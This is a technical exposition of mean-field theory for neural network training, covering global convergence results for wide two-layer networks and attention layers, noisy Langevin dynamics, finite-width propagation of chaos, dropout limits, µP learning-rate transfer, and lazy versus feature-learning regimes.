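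The boundary construction also requires the first variation to have levels arbitrarily close to zero at which its gradient over the directions never vanishes. Chizat and Bach consider this condition unimportant in practice because the known counterexamples are artificial. For ReLU networks, *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (2020) establishes the condition in dimension two but gives evidence that it may fail in high dimension. ReLU's gradient also jumps at its kink, so the 2018 theorem covers ReLU networks only after a change of parameters in which each weight enters as its signed square. The 2020 paper treats the ordinary parameters and replaces the sphere with a requirement that every open cone of directions contain some mass.

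If neurons already sit everywhere, they can reach the lowest loss without moving, because freezing their input weights and training only the output weights is an ordinary convex problem. Chizat and Bach argue that this takes a number of neurons exponential in the dimension, whereas training that moves the neurons needs only slightly more than the smallest network that solves the task. Their evidence is a set of small synthetic problems. In one, the target was a ReLU network with four neurons, and training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. The neurons in that problem moved in a plane, where 100 of them already cover the directions well, so the result is weak evidence about how much coverage is needed. Their report that modest numbers of neurons also suffice in high-dimensional problems is better evidence.

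### Convergence is a premise, and there is no rate

The theorem shows that if the flow converges, its limit has the lowest possible loss, but it does not show that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach could not rule out a flow that never converges, although they consider it unlikely when the weights stay bounded. The theorem also does not cover the more common case of logistic loss with classes that the network can separate perfectly. There, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. No distribution reaches zero loss, so the flow cannot converge to a minimum, even if the loss keeps falling. A penalty on the weights can restore a minimum, but it changes the objective.

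The proof also doesn't establish how long neurons take to escape. Suppose the region holds a millionth of the neurons, and their weight vectors all have length at least 1 and grow at a rate of 0.01. These neurons contribute appreciably to the average squared length after about 700 units of intrinsic time. If the rate is 0.0001, this takes about 70,000 units. The theorem gives no lower bound on the rate, and a flow may approach and leave many bad resting points on its way.

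Peyré also points out that nobody knows how many neurons suffice. In 40 dimensions, for example, only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ of all directions lie within 30 degrees of a given direction, so a random network of practical size would have no neuron pointing in any of them. Whether this matters depends on how large the escape regions are for a real task.

### Other activations, and a layer of attention

Large models now mostly use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, which are not homogeneous in their input weights. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, separate the escape argument from exact homogeneity. They keep one structural property, that each neuron's contribution is linear in its output weights, and they allow several outputs, so a becomes a vector and the first variation becomes the inner product of a and g(w). Along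 any neuron's path,

d(|a|²/2)/ds = −⟨a, g(w)⟩

The output weights grow for as long as the first variation at the neuron is negative.

An escape region for a distribution ρ is a set of parameters that contains an open set and keeps the first variation negative in the following sense: if a neuron starts in the region and the distribution stays close enough to ρ in W2, the first variation at that neuron always stays below some fixed negative number −η. Petit and colleagues prove that if every non-optimal distribution has an escape region, and the starting distribution gives every open set some mass, then any W2 limit is a global minimum. If the limit were not optimal, then once the distribution was near it, an escape region holding a share p of the neurons would add at least 2ηp to the average of |a|² in each unit of time. The average would grow without bound, which contradicts convergence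 in W2. The starting distribution may be Gaussian, as it often is in practice, whereas the 2018 theorem required bounded starting output weights and, for ReLU networks, bounded starting input weights too.

Finding the escape regions is the hard part, and they do it in three ways.

| Networks covered | Where the escaping neurons sit | Main extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, tanh or softsign, one output | Large output weight of the right sign, input weights wherever the first variation is then negative | Data with a continuous density that decays fast enough; regular level sets |
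| GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU or softplus, any number of outputs | Input and output weights both large, with neither far larger than the other | Data with a density; regular level sets |
| Sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, Mish or softplus, any number of outputs | Input weights in a narrow tube around a stable point, output weights large | \|g\|² has a sharp local peak for every non-optimal distribution |

The construction for sigmoid and tanh also repairs the 2018 proof. When input weights are very large, a bounded activation barely changes with them, and the inward push at the edge of the region becomes weak. Petit and colleagues add a condition that keeps errors in the push smaller than the push itself. For GELU and its relatives, they rely on these activations being close to ReLU for large inputs, which makes the behavior at large weights almost homogeneous. This result does not directly apply to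 a finite training set, which has no density.

With several outputs, a neuron's vector of output weights can rotate while it grows, and this may move the input weights out of the favourable region. The difficulty is new because with one output, the output weight's direction is only a sign, which is fixed once the weight is large. The tube solves this by tying each direction of the output vector to a stable point for the input weights. This requires the condition on |g|², which would have to hold for every non-optimal distribution. Petit and colleagues assume this condition rather than derive it from properties of a learning task.

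The same construction covers a single softmax attention layer, the component language models use to combine information from different words. Each attention head uses a matrix A to score every token in the context, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, averages the tokens with those weights, and multiplies the average by a value matrix V. Heads take the place of neurons, with V as the output weight and A as the input weight, and the limit has infinitely many heads. Under the condition on |g|², any W2 limit of the flow in A and V is a global minimum.

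In ordinary training, A is the product of two smaller matrices, the key and query matrices, which gradient descent adjusts separately. The gradients with respect to these matrices grow too fast for the theory, so Petit and colleagues optimize A directly, which can give it a higher rank than the product would allow. The theorem therefore describes a relaxed version of attention without the other layers of a transformer. It also assumes convergence and gives no rate.

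### The predicted failure

The failed run that Mei and colleagues predicted from their equation had a convex loss and an initial distribution that covered the whole parameter space, but it lacked homogeneity. Each neuron contributed h(w·x) with no output weight, so no neuron could have more weight than the others, and the few that began far enough from zero could not make up for the rest.

Training can also succeed without homogeneity. On the same task, Mei and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent comes close to the lowest error if the activation increases steadily instead of dipping, again with no output weights. The starting weights must have uniformly random directions and lengths with a bounded density, and the initial error must be below that of a network that always outputs zero. The number of steps is then proportional to the input dimension and does not depend on the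 number of neurons. This guarantee is much stronger than Chizat and Bach's, but it relies on the rotational symmetry of the data.

### Adding noise to every neuron

Noise can also fill gaps. Suppose that after every step we add a little independent Gaussian noise to each neuron's parameters, along with a penalty that stops them from drifting to infinity. This deliberate noise differs from minibatch noise, which depends on the data and hits all neurons at once. The wide-network limit is the mean-field Langevin dynamics,

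∂ρ/∂s = ∇·(ρ∇(δF/δρ)) + TΔρ

where F is now the error plus the penalty and T is the temperature. It is the Wasserstein gradient flow of a free energy for the neuron distribution, F(ρ) − T H(ρ), with H the entropy.

The entropy term changes what a resting point can look like. Without noise, the first variation must be flat only where there are neurons. With noise there are neurons everywhere, and a resting distribution must satisfy

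ρ(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) δF/δρ(θ))

across the whole space. When F is convex, only one distribution does so, and it minimises the free energy. Mei and colleagues proved that, under smoothness and boundedness conditions, the flow converges to it from any start with finite free energy. Neither coverage nor homogeneity is needed, and convergence is now a conclusion. The error at the limit exceeds the best possible by at most a multiple of DT, where D is the number of parameters per neuron.

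An exponential rate requires one more ingredient. For the current distribution ρ, let p be the density proportional to exp(−(1/T) δF/δρ), which is where the neurons would settle if the landscape stopped changing. The distance from ρ to p can be measured by the relative entropy, KL(ρ|p) = ∫ ρ log(ρ/p). The distribution p satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α > 0 if, for every ν,

KL(ν|p) ≤ (1/2α) ∫ ν |∇log(ν/p)|² dθ

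In words, a distribution that is far from p must have a steep slope relative to p. The neurons' velocity is −T∇log(ρ/p), so the free energy falls at the rate T² ∫ ρ|∇log(ρ/p)|², which is at least 2αT² KL(ρ|p). Convexity implies that the free energy exceeds its minimum by at most T·KL(ρ|p). Together these give

excess free energy at time s ≤ e^(−2αTs) × excess free energy at the start

provided the same α works for p throughout training. Chizat and, independently, Nitanda and colleagues proved this in 2022, according to the history in Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*.

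### Why a little noise can take forever

The constant α often shrinks very quickly as the temperature falls. Suppose p has two peaks with a valley between them, and let ν be p confined to one peak. The two distributions are far apart in relative entropy, but ν/p has a slope only in the valley, where there is almost no mass, so the inequality can hold only if α is tiny. At low temperature the mass in the valley is of order e^(−B/T), where B is the height of the loss barrier between the peaks.

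In the double-well example, a point in the higher well must cross a barrier of 0.72 to reach the lower one. Kramers' formula, the standard estimate for such crossings, gives an average wait of about 1,550 units of time when T = 0.1 and about two million when T = 0.05. At T = 0.1, more than 99% of the mass eventually sits in the lower well, compared with 53% without noise from the same Gaussian start. However, the noise also keeps the average loss about 0.05 above the minimum. Lowering T reduces this excess but lengthens the wait.

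For networks, the compromise gets worse as the dimension D grows. The excess error is of order DT, so a fixed accuracy requires a temperature T of order 1/D. Mei and colleagues expect convergence times of order e^(O(D)) in general, though they add that some problems take a time that does not grow with D. Noise might therefore in principle make their failed run, which had 320 weights per neuron, succeed, but the general theory does not guarantee this in any feasible time.

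The log-Sobolev inequality is also hard to prove when the output weights are trained. The usual proofs need each neuron's contribution to stay bounded, but escape works because that contribution can grow without limit. Earlier work therefore fixed or clipped the output weights. *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* (Takakura and Suzuki, 2024) avoids this problem by letting the output weights adjust instantly to the input weights. It proves exponential convergence for the input weights, but the constant still shrinks exponentially as the regularisation and noise are reduced together. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves exponential convergence for a single attention layer with noise and a fixed context, but assumes the log-Sobolev inequality.

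### Faster rates and deeper networks in 2026

Wang and Chizat show that training converges at a sharper rate near the end, once the distribution is close enough to its limit. This rate depends on the limit's Poincaré constant, which is never smaller than its log-Sobolev constant. The Poincaré constant compares the variance of a function with its average squared slope. The new rate is exact if neurons do not interact. It helps less in the double well, where the Poincaré constant is also exponentially small in B/T.

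All of these theorems concern a single layer of neurons or heads, and Peyré describes the extension to deeper networks as largely open. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) analyze deep networks of finite width by following the run distribution instead of the neuron distribution. They add Gaussian noise and a weight penalty to gradient flow, and bound the expected training loss by a curve that decays exponentially to a floor, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature.

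The proof avoids the log-Sobolev constant because it doesn't require the run distribution to reach equilibrium. It uses the n × n matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on the n training examples. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is λ, the squared norm of the gradient of the loss L is at least 2λL/n, so a run cannot stop at a high loss while λ is positive. At random initialisation, a very small λ is extremely improbable. The weight penalty is matched to the initial Gaussian distribution, so without the loss, the penalty and the noise together would leave this distribution unchanged. An inequality modelled on the second law of thermodynamics then shows that events that are rare enough at the start remain rare throughout training.

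In the paper's experiments, the gradients of the outputs moved well away from their initial values, so the proof does not seem to apply only to lazy training. But it requires very wide networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if the data are well spread out, the inverse temperature must be at least n, the number of training examples, and the width must be at least n times the inverse temperature. For 50,000 examples, that means 2.5 billion neurons in each layer.

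## How well the infinite-width description fits networks of real width and depth

Most of these convergence theorems are about infinitely wide networks. They apply to a network with a thousand neurons only while it stays close to its infinite-width limit, and the basic proof that it stays close covers only a short period of training.

### Why the basic guarantee runs out

Propagation of chaos, the near-independence of neurons that started out independent, becomes exact as the width N grows ("chaos" here is an old word for independence). For any two neurons and any two bounded continuous functions f and g,

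E[f(θ₁) g(θ₂)] → E[f(θ)] · E[g(θ)] as N → ∞

where θ on the right follows the mean-field distribution at the same moment in training.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, distinguish this from a weaker and a stronger property. The weaker property is that the finite network's output approaches the infinite network's, which is what matters for accuracy. The stronger property is that neurons stay close, on average, to the imaginary copies that Mei and colleagues use in their proof.

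The basic bound follows the largest distance Δ between any neuron and its copy. The finite number of neurons changes the force on each one by some ε of order 1/√N, and the displacements change it further, by at most ΛΔ, where Λ limits how quickly forces change with position. So

dΔ/ds ≤ ΛΔ + ε

Grönwall's inequality then says that Δ cannot exceed the solution with an equals sign:

Δ(s) ≤ (ε/Λ)(e^(Λs) − 1)

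With Λ = 1 and ε = 1/√N, the bound stays below 0.1 until s = 2.4 for ten thousand neurons, 4.6 for a million, and 6.9 for a hundred million. Each hundredfold increase in width adds about 2.3 units of time, so the guarantee's duration grows only logarithmically with N.

### Longer guarantees without noise

This bound treats every neuron as if it were the most unstable neuron at its worst moment. Glasgow and colleagues start instead from a more exact equation for the displacement Δᵢ of neuron i from its copy:

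dΔᵢ/ds ≈ DᵢΔᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ + εᵢ

The matrix Dᵢ describes how neuron i's velocity changes with its own position, and it magnifies displacements where the landscape is not convex. The matrices Hᵢⱼ describe how the other neurons' displacements affect neuron i, and on their own they could only shrink the total squared displacement. Combined with Dᵢ, however, they can transfer an error that has grown in one neuron to another that is about to enter its own unstable phase. A chain of such transfers could produce exponential growth even if no single neuron magnifies errors much.

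The 2025 theorem rules this out for networks whose neurons stay on the unit sphere, have no trainable output weights, and learn a target built from a finite set of "teacher" neurons. Its main conditions are:

- Close to a teacher neuron, the landscape is convex enough to pull neurons in.
- No neuron magnifies a small displacement by more than a polynomial in the input dimension d and the training time T.
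- Neurons that are still far from the teachers pick up errors from others only weakly, at an average rate of order 1/T.
- The symmetries of the problem make the teachers interchangeable.

Up to time T, the distance between the finite and infinite neuron distributions is then at most 1/√N times a polynomial in d and T, provided there are at least as many training examples as neurons.

The main example is a target that depends on the input only through a single direction. Neurons start almost perpendicular to this direction and turn towards it very slowly. In a simplified version, the alignment α between a neuron and the direction grows at the rate α³, and a small error in α grows by the same factor as the neuron's speed. The alignment takes about 50 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 1, and an error made at the start of that period grows a thousandfold by the end. Grönwall's inequality, which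 assumes the worst sensitivity throughout, would allow the error to grow by a factor of more than 10⁶⁴.

The width the theorem requires for this type of target is polynomial in the input dimension d, but it is at least d⁵² neurons, or 10⁵² for inputs with ten coordinates. Glasgow and colleagues found much better agreement than the theorem guarantees in simulations that compared a network with a far wider one containing the same initial neurons. Once N was large enough, the squared difference in output fell at least as fast as 1/N in every problem they tried, including several that violated their assumptions. They looked for a target for which propagation of chaos fails and did not find one.

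They do describe a failure in theory, caused by the escape mechanism that Chizat and Bach rely on. If neurons can grow without limit, an infinitely wide network can learn by amplifying the tiny share of neurons that start well aligned. For the target above, ignoring constants, this takes time of order √d and uses a share e^(−√d) of the neurons. A network of polynomial width has no such neurons and needs time of order d. With d = 10,000, the infinite network finishes after about 100 units of time and the finite one after about 10,000, so the infinite-width limit poorly predicts the training time of any network that could be built.

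A different argument covers the end of training. In the linear network that learned to reproduce its input, a neuron (u, v) moves with velocity 2(1 − c)(v, u), where c rises to 1 as the network learns. The sensitivity of this velocity to the neuron's position is 2(1 − c), which falls to zero. Its integral over all of training is 0.44, so it can magnify an early error in the position by at most e^0.44, or about 1.55, however long training continues.

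*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) proves a general version for smooth activations. Suppose the infinite network's excess loss (its loss above the lowest possible) falls at least as fast as s^(−c) for some c > 2, and the slow initial phase is short enough. Then the squared difference between the two networks' outputs stays below a polynomial in d times N^(−min(1, c/6)) for all time. The dependence on N is N^(−1/2) when the excess loss falls like s⁻³, and the full 1/N when it falls like s⁻⁶. The result also covers finite training sets and finite step sizes.

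The theorem bounds only the difference in outputs. Neurons may keep drifting from their copies in directions that barely affect the output, since almost nothing pulls them back. Agreement late in training is also less impressive than it sounds, because from some point on the proof uses only that both networks have nearly fitted the target. The theorem also assumes a speed of convergence, which Chizat and Bach's theorem does not provide. Glasgow and Bruna checked this assumption on synthetic problems and found that the loss often fell fast enough when the target distribution of neurons was smooth.

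### Longer guarantees with noise

Adding independent Gaussian noise to each neuron makes the effect of old errors on the distribution fade, so bounds can hold for all time without an assumption about how fast the loss falls, though they need a log-Sobolev inequality. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) assumes this inequality for the equilibrium distribution of each neuron with all the others held fixed, and obtains a finite-width error of order 1/N for N neurons. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) describes another method, which bounds the log-Sobolev constant of the whole N-neuron system independently of N and then adds an ordinary bound for short times.

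These guarantees often do not ensure fast training. When the log-Sobolev constant is exponentially small, as it is for a double well at low temperature, the finite network tracks its infinite-width limit indefinitely, but both may take exponentially long to learn anything.

### Randomness that width does not remove

Mei and colleagues' error bound indicates that adding neurons does not remove the noise from random examples. *Conservative SPDEs as Fluctuating Mean Field Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi, 2022) starts from the SDE approximation of SGD and shows that, over a fixed period, the mean squared gap from the deterministic mean-field flow is of order η + 1/N, where η is the learning rate and N is the number of neurons. With η = 0.01, increasing N from 10,000 to a million reduces this sum from 0.0101 to 0.010001.

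Gess and colleagues therefore keep the learning rate fixed while N grows. The limit is then a stochastic partial differential equation. A velocity field still carries the density along, but it has a random part that all neurons share. The equation conserves mass, as the continuity equation does. Even infinitely wide networks that start from the same distribution end up with different neuron distributions if they see the data in a different order.

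A central limit theorem also holds for small learning rates η. If the noise from the examples is at least comparable to the noise from the initial draw of neurons, the deviation from the deterministic flow, divided by √η, approaches the solution of a linear stochastic equation. Deviations are then roughly Gaussian, and dividing the learning rate by four halves their typical size.

### Dropout: when there is no flow

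A wide limit need not be a flow at all. Dropout is a common technique that switches off a random subset of neurons at each step and scales up the others to compensate. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, worked out its limits for gradient descent with a squared loss and bounded, smooth neurons. If each neuron stays on with probability q, an active neuron takes a step of size η/q, and about Nq neurons are active at a time. How these two numbers and η behave as N grows determines the limit:

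| η | Step size η/q | Active neurons Nq | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to 0 | Goes to 0 | Grows without bound | Wasserstein gradient flow, unaffected by dropout |
| Goes to 0 | Goes to 0 | Stays finite | Wasserstein gradient flow with an added penalty |
| Goes to 0 | Stays positive | Grows without bound | Neurons jump at random times |
| Stays positive | Stays positive | Grows without bound | A share q of the neurons jumps at every step |
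| Goes to 0 | Stays positive | Stays finite | Jumps with random forces (conjectured) |

Write a for the limiting value of η/q. In the third case the density obeys

∂ρ/∂s = (ρ̃ − ρ)/a

where ρ̃ is the distribution that would result if every neuron took one gradient step of size a. Mass leaves one place and arrives at another without visiting the points between, so it can cross an empty gap that would block a flow. As a goes to zero the jumps become small and frequent, and the gradient flow returns.

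Much of the theory of dropout concerns the penalty, but the penalty remains in wide networks only if the learning rate is of order 1/N or smaller, which makes training impractically slow. Chizat and colleagues trained a 4,000-neuron ReLU network to distinguish two MNIST digits, and found that masking neurons only when applying the gradient worked almost as well as full dropout. At least on this small task, the random jumps account for most of the benefit.

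### Why depth breaks the simple picture

A two-layer network is easy to describe as a cloud of points because each neuron has its own D parameters, and D does not depend on the width. In a network with two hidden layers of N neurons each, the weight Wⱼᵢ connects neuron i in the first layer to neuron j in the second, so it belongs to both. Neuron j has N incoming weights, so representing it as a point would require a space whose dimension grows with the width. No single distribution over a fixed parameter space can represent the N² weights between the layers.

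Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, replaces the point with a conditional distribution, which gives a random weight for each neuron in the previous layer. When a neuron averages its inputs over a very wide layer, the randomness cancels and only the conditional mean of the weights matters. The derivation is heuristic. In a test on MNIST with four-layer networks of 100 to 1,600 neurons per hidden layer, the training curves of the wider networks nearly coincided. Rigorous versions came later, but Petit and colleagues note that these versions require elaborate families of interacting random fields.

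If the hidden weights start out independent with mean zero, averaging also makes each neuron's input in the second hidden layer shrink like 1/√N, so in the limit these neurons all receive zero input. The maximal update parametrization (µP), introduced by Yang and Hu in 2021, avoids this by giving the initial hidden weights a typical size of 1/√N, which keeps their random sum at order one. Training then changes each weight by about 1/N. These changes are much smaller than the initial weights, but they are aligned with the incoming signals, so their N contributions also add up to order one.

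Dynamical mean-field theory describes this kind of limit by following one typical neuron per layer through its history of responses to the training examples. The neuron's motion depends on kernels, layer-wide averages that measure how similarly the layer responds to two examples at two times. Averaging over typical neurons must give the same kernels. Since a neuron's motion also depends on its past, the theory is not a Wasserstein gradient flow of a distribution of weights, even when gradient flow trains the network.

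Residual networks restore a fixed parameter space. Each block reads a shared vector and adds a small correction to it. If the vector has a fixed length d, each neuron needs only d weights to read it and d to write to it, however many neurons and blocks there are. With infinitely many blocks, depth becomes continuous, and the network consists of one distribution of neurons at each depth. Attention heads also read and write a vector of fixed length, so each head's parameters are a point in a fixed space. Petit and colleagues cite work that proves convergence for infinitely many heads and infinite depth when the initial loss is small.

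| Limit | What grows | What the theory follows | Wasserstein gradient flow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer mean field | Neurons | One distribution of neurons | Yes |
| Multilayer mean field | Neurons in every hidden layer | Weights conditional on neighbouring neurons | Not over one fixed parameter space |
| Dynamical mean-field theory | Usually neurons in every layer | Histories of typical neurons, and kernels | No |
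| Residual depth | Blocks | A distribution of neurons at each depth | Yes, with a distance adapted to depth |
| Many heads | Attention heads in a layer | A distribution of heads | Yes |

Larger language models usually have longer shared vectors as well as more blocks and heads, so the last two limits leave out part of how real models grow. For width, *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) compared the output distribution of an attention layer with its theoretical limit at widths from 16 to 1,024. The gap shrank steadily as width increased, and the two distributions still matched at width 256 even with 256 heads. This supports the limit as a description of a layer's random output, but the comparison did not test how the layer trains.

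### The 2023 comparison across widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), the main test on realistic data, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained residual image networks (ResNets) and transformers in µP, mostly without repeating data. If the infinite-width theory holds, sufficiently wide networks should agree in their losses, predictions for individual examples and internal representations.

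| Task | Network | Width needed for close agreement | Training period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (five million small images) | ResNet | About 128 | One full pass |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet | About 512 | Four passes with heavily altered images |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Transformer | About 4,000 | One full pass |

On CIFAR-5m, the loss curves nearly coincided throughout training. On ImageNet and in language modelling, they coincided early on, and then the narrower networks fell behind one after another, the narrowest first. The widths in the table were realistic even then, as GPT-3 had a width of 12,288.

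The internal comparison is more informative. Before training, the inputs to neurons in the last block of a ResNet-18 had a Gaussian distribution, as expected with random weights. After training on CIFAR-5m, the distribution was clearly not Gaussian but still had nearly the same shape at every large width, so the agreement cannot be left over from initialisation. Attention matrices in the transformers also converged as width grew.

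Vyas and colleagues used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for the infinite one. Their results, like Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's histograms, show that a limit probably exists but do not test a particular equation for it. They also fitted the late-training loss at width N with

loss = D + C N^(−β)

and the fit was excellent on both ImageNet and Wikitext-103. This supports the existence of a limit, since the loss levels off at D. But the exponent β differed between tasks and was far from 1, the value that theories of small corrections to the infinite-width limit predict. Late in training, then, a real network is not just an infinite network plus a small 1/N correction.

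Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the differences between random seeds, but on the harder tasks the averaged networks still did worse than a single wide one. Most of the gap came from a bias that all the narrow networks shared.

To find the source of this bias, Vyas and colleagues studied lazy training, a simpler case in which the error splits into independent components that decay at fixed rates. Narrow and wide networks had nearly the same rates, but in narrow networks more of the target fell into the slow components. Suppose one component of the squared error decays at rate 2 and another at rate 0.2. If a wide network has 10% of its initial error in the slow component and a narrow one has 20%, then after 5 units of time the narrow network's loss is about twice as large. Averaging over seeds does not remove this gap if each seed has the same 20%. The trained ResNets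 showed a similar pattern.

Repeating data weakens the agreement. When Vyas and colleagues made many passes over 200,000 of the CIFAR-5m images, training loss still varied with width among the widest networks, although test performance converged. With 50,000 images and half the labels noisy, some groups of narrow networks beat groups of wider ones on test data.

All these comparisons hold training time fixed while width grows. Developers generally train larger models on more data, and the width needed for agreement with the infinite-width limit increases with training time. The experiments therefore leave open whether models get closer to that limit when width and training time grow together.

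### Learning rates that transfer across width

In µP, the best learning rate for a small network is often close to the best for a much wider one, a practical consequence of these limits that several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine. Developers can therefore tune a small network and reuse its learning rate for the wider one. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that in the standard parametrization, the size of an update relative to the weights changes with width, so the learning rate needs tuning again.

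Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proves that transfer occurs in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. A single example shows why. Let the network have L trainable hidden matrices, and let the input x have d coordinates and squared length d. In the limit of infinite width, µP starts the output at zero, and one gradient step of size η moves it to ηLy, where y is the target. The loss is then

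½ y² (ηL − 1)²

which is smallest at η = 1/L for any large width. In the standard parametrization the output weights start out larger, so the same step changes the output about N times as much. The best learning rate therefore goes to zero, and in Hayou's experiments it fell roughly like 1/N.

The theorem extends to any fixed number of steps if the limiting loss has a single best learning rate. Hayou also observed transfer in ReLU networks with 3, 9 and 27 layers trained with the optimizer Adam, which the proof does not cover. Near the end of training, a wider range of learning rates worked almost equally well, which makes transfer easier to achieve but less informative. For large language models, Yang and colleagues reported that transfer worked at the scale of GPT-3, while others have found µP less reliable.

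Successful transfer is good evidence that µP keeps the effect of a step at the same scale across widths, which is a modest property. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) traces the µP rule to a linear estimate of how far the first step moves the signals inside the network. In 2024, Noci and colleagues proposed an explanation that goes beyond the first step. In µP, the sharpness of the loss stays nearly the same across widths, and sharpness limits how large a step can be.

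Learning-rate transfer does not show that a narrow network follows the infinite-width solution, because two networks can have the same best learning rate and still reach very different losses. This appears to happen in language modelling, where narrow networks in µP fall behind wide ones even though learning rates have transferred at large scale.

Learning-rate transfer is also not evidence for gradient flow. Hayou's limit keeps the learning rate η fixed as the width grows, so the infinitely wide network still trains in separate steps. Its output is linear in η after one step but contains higher powers of η after two. Gradient flow would be a good approximation only if the best learning rate were small enough for the steps to follow a continuous path closely.

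## What the flow says about learned features and generalisation

In µP and in the mean-field scaling, each neuron moves a finite, nonzero distance during training even as the network's width goes to infinity. Under other scalings, a very wide network can fit its training data while its neurons barely move. Both kinds can reach a low training loss but may need very different numbers of examples to predict well on new data.

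### How far one neuron moves

Multiply the network's average by a factor κ:

ŷ(x) = (κ/N) Σᵢ aᵢ h(wᵢ·x)

This is the mean-field scaling when κ = 1 and the scaling that Fang and colleagues give for lazy training when κ = √N.

Suppose a network of N neurons is trained on one input with target 1. Neuron i contributes aᵢwᵢ²/2, and the output is κ/N times the sum of these contributions. The output weights aᵢ are fixed, half at 1 and half at −1. Every input weight wᵢ starts at 1, so the output starts at zero. Gradient flow changes wᵢ at a rate proportional to aᵢwᵢ, so the positive neurons' weights grow to e^u while the negative ones' shrink to e^(−u). The output is then (κ/2) sinh(2u), and training stops when sinh(2u) = 2/κ. If κ = 1, a positive neuron's weight ends at 2.06 at any width. If κ = √N, it ends at about 1 + 1/√N. This second network is lazy, but it still fits the target because all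 N small changes increase the output.

The movement matters because of how a correction at one input affects the output at another. Under the mean-field flow,

dŷ(x)/ds = 2 E[(y′ − ŷ(x′)) K(x, x′)], with K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇σ(x; θ)·∇σ(x′; θ) dρ(θ)

where the expectation is over training examples (x′, y′) and ρ is the neuron distribution. K is the tangent kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs look to the network. If K never changes, the equation for ŷ is linear and the network is a kernel method, which predicts from training examples using a fixed notion of similarity. In lazy training the random starting weights determine that notion before the network has seen any data. Under the mean-field scaling ρ moves, and K moves with it. This is feature learning.

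| Neurons | Weight moves, κ = 1 | K changes, κ = 1 | Weight moves, κ = √N | K changes, κ = √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 124% | 0.10 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.06 | 124% | 0.010 | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 124% | 0.0010 | 0.0002% |

Width alone does not cause laziness. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that essentially any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and κ is large. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/κ, and the output differs by the same order from that of a model linear in its weights.

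They also trained widened image networks in the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy was 61.7% for one architecture and 56.7% for another, compared with 89.7% and 91.0% after ordinary training. The lazy networks' accuracy on the training images was just as low, at 61.0% and 55.0%, because gradient descent made slow progress on the linearised problem. The experiment therefore shows that lazy training does not explain these networks' success, but it is a poor measure of how badly a fixed kernel generalises. Another method with fixed random features reached 84.2%. A cleaner comparison used two-layer networks learning from a three-neuron "teacher" network with 100-dimensional inputs. As the networks widened, test error grew under the lazy scaling and stayed near zero under the mean-field scaling.

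### Targets that depend on a few directions

Theorists mostly study feature learning with single-index targets, y = φ(u·x), where the input x has d Gaussian coordinates and y depends only on the component of x along one hidden direction u. A multi-index target depends on a few such directions.

A kernel from a random start has no preferred direction, so it treats a cubic function of u·x as just one of many cubic polynomials in d variables. For d = 100, these polynomials have 171,700 cubic terms. A network that turns its neurons towards u has to learn only the 100 components of u and then a function of one variable.

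| Target | Examples needed by a feature-learning network | Examples needed by a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-ℓ polynomial of one direction, with every lower-degree component present | Order d | Order d^ℓ |
| Some polynomials of degree p | Order d² | At least order d^p |
| Parity of k of the d coordinates | Order d | At least order d^k |

*Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2023) is the source of the first row, and the other two come from earlier work that Takakura and Suzuki review. For d = 1,000 and k = 3, the last row means about a thousand examples instead of a billion, ignoring constants. The parity result saves data but requires training time exponential in d. The d² result uses a procedure that takes one gradient step on the input weights and then trains only the output weights, so it is not a theorem about the full flow.

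The advantage also depends on the target having a component that neurons can detect early. In d dimensions, a random neuron's alignment with u is about 1/√d, and the target's degree-k component pulls on the neuron with a strength proportional to that alignment to the power k − 1. A linear component therefore pulls at full strength from the start, while a degree-4 component pulls about a million times more weakly when d = 10,000. The target's information exponent k* is the lowest degree it contains, not counting the constant. For k* of at least 4, Glasgow and colleagues prove that d^Θ(k*) examples and neurons (d to a power proportional to k*) are enough. The number of examples a fixed kernel needs has the same form, so this theorem alone does not establish an advantage over kernels.

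### Kernels that adapt to the data

Takakura and Suzuki describe feature learning as the choice of a kernel. Since their output weights adjust instantly, only the distribution μ of the input weights evolves. This distribution defines a kernel,

k(x, x′) = ∫ h(x; w) h(x′; w) dμ(w)

and the best output weights are the solution of an ordinary kernel problem. For a single output, the first variation of their objective at w is, up to a constant factor,

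−(λₐ/2) a(w)² + (λ_w/2) |w|²

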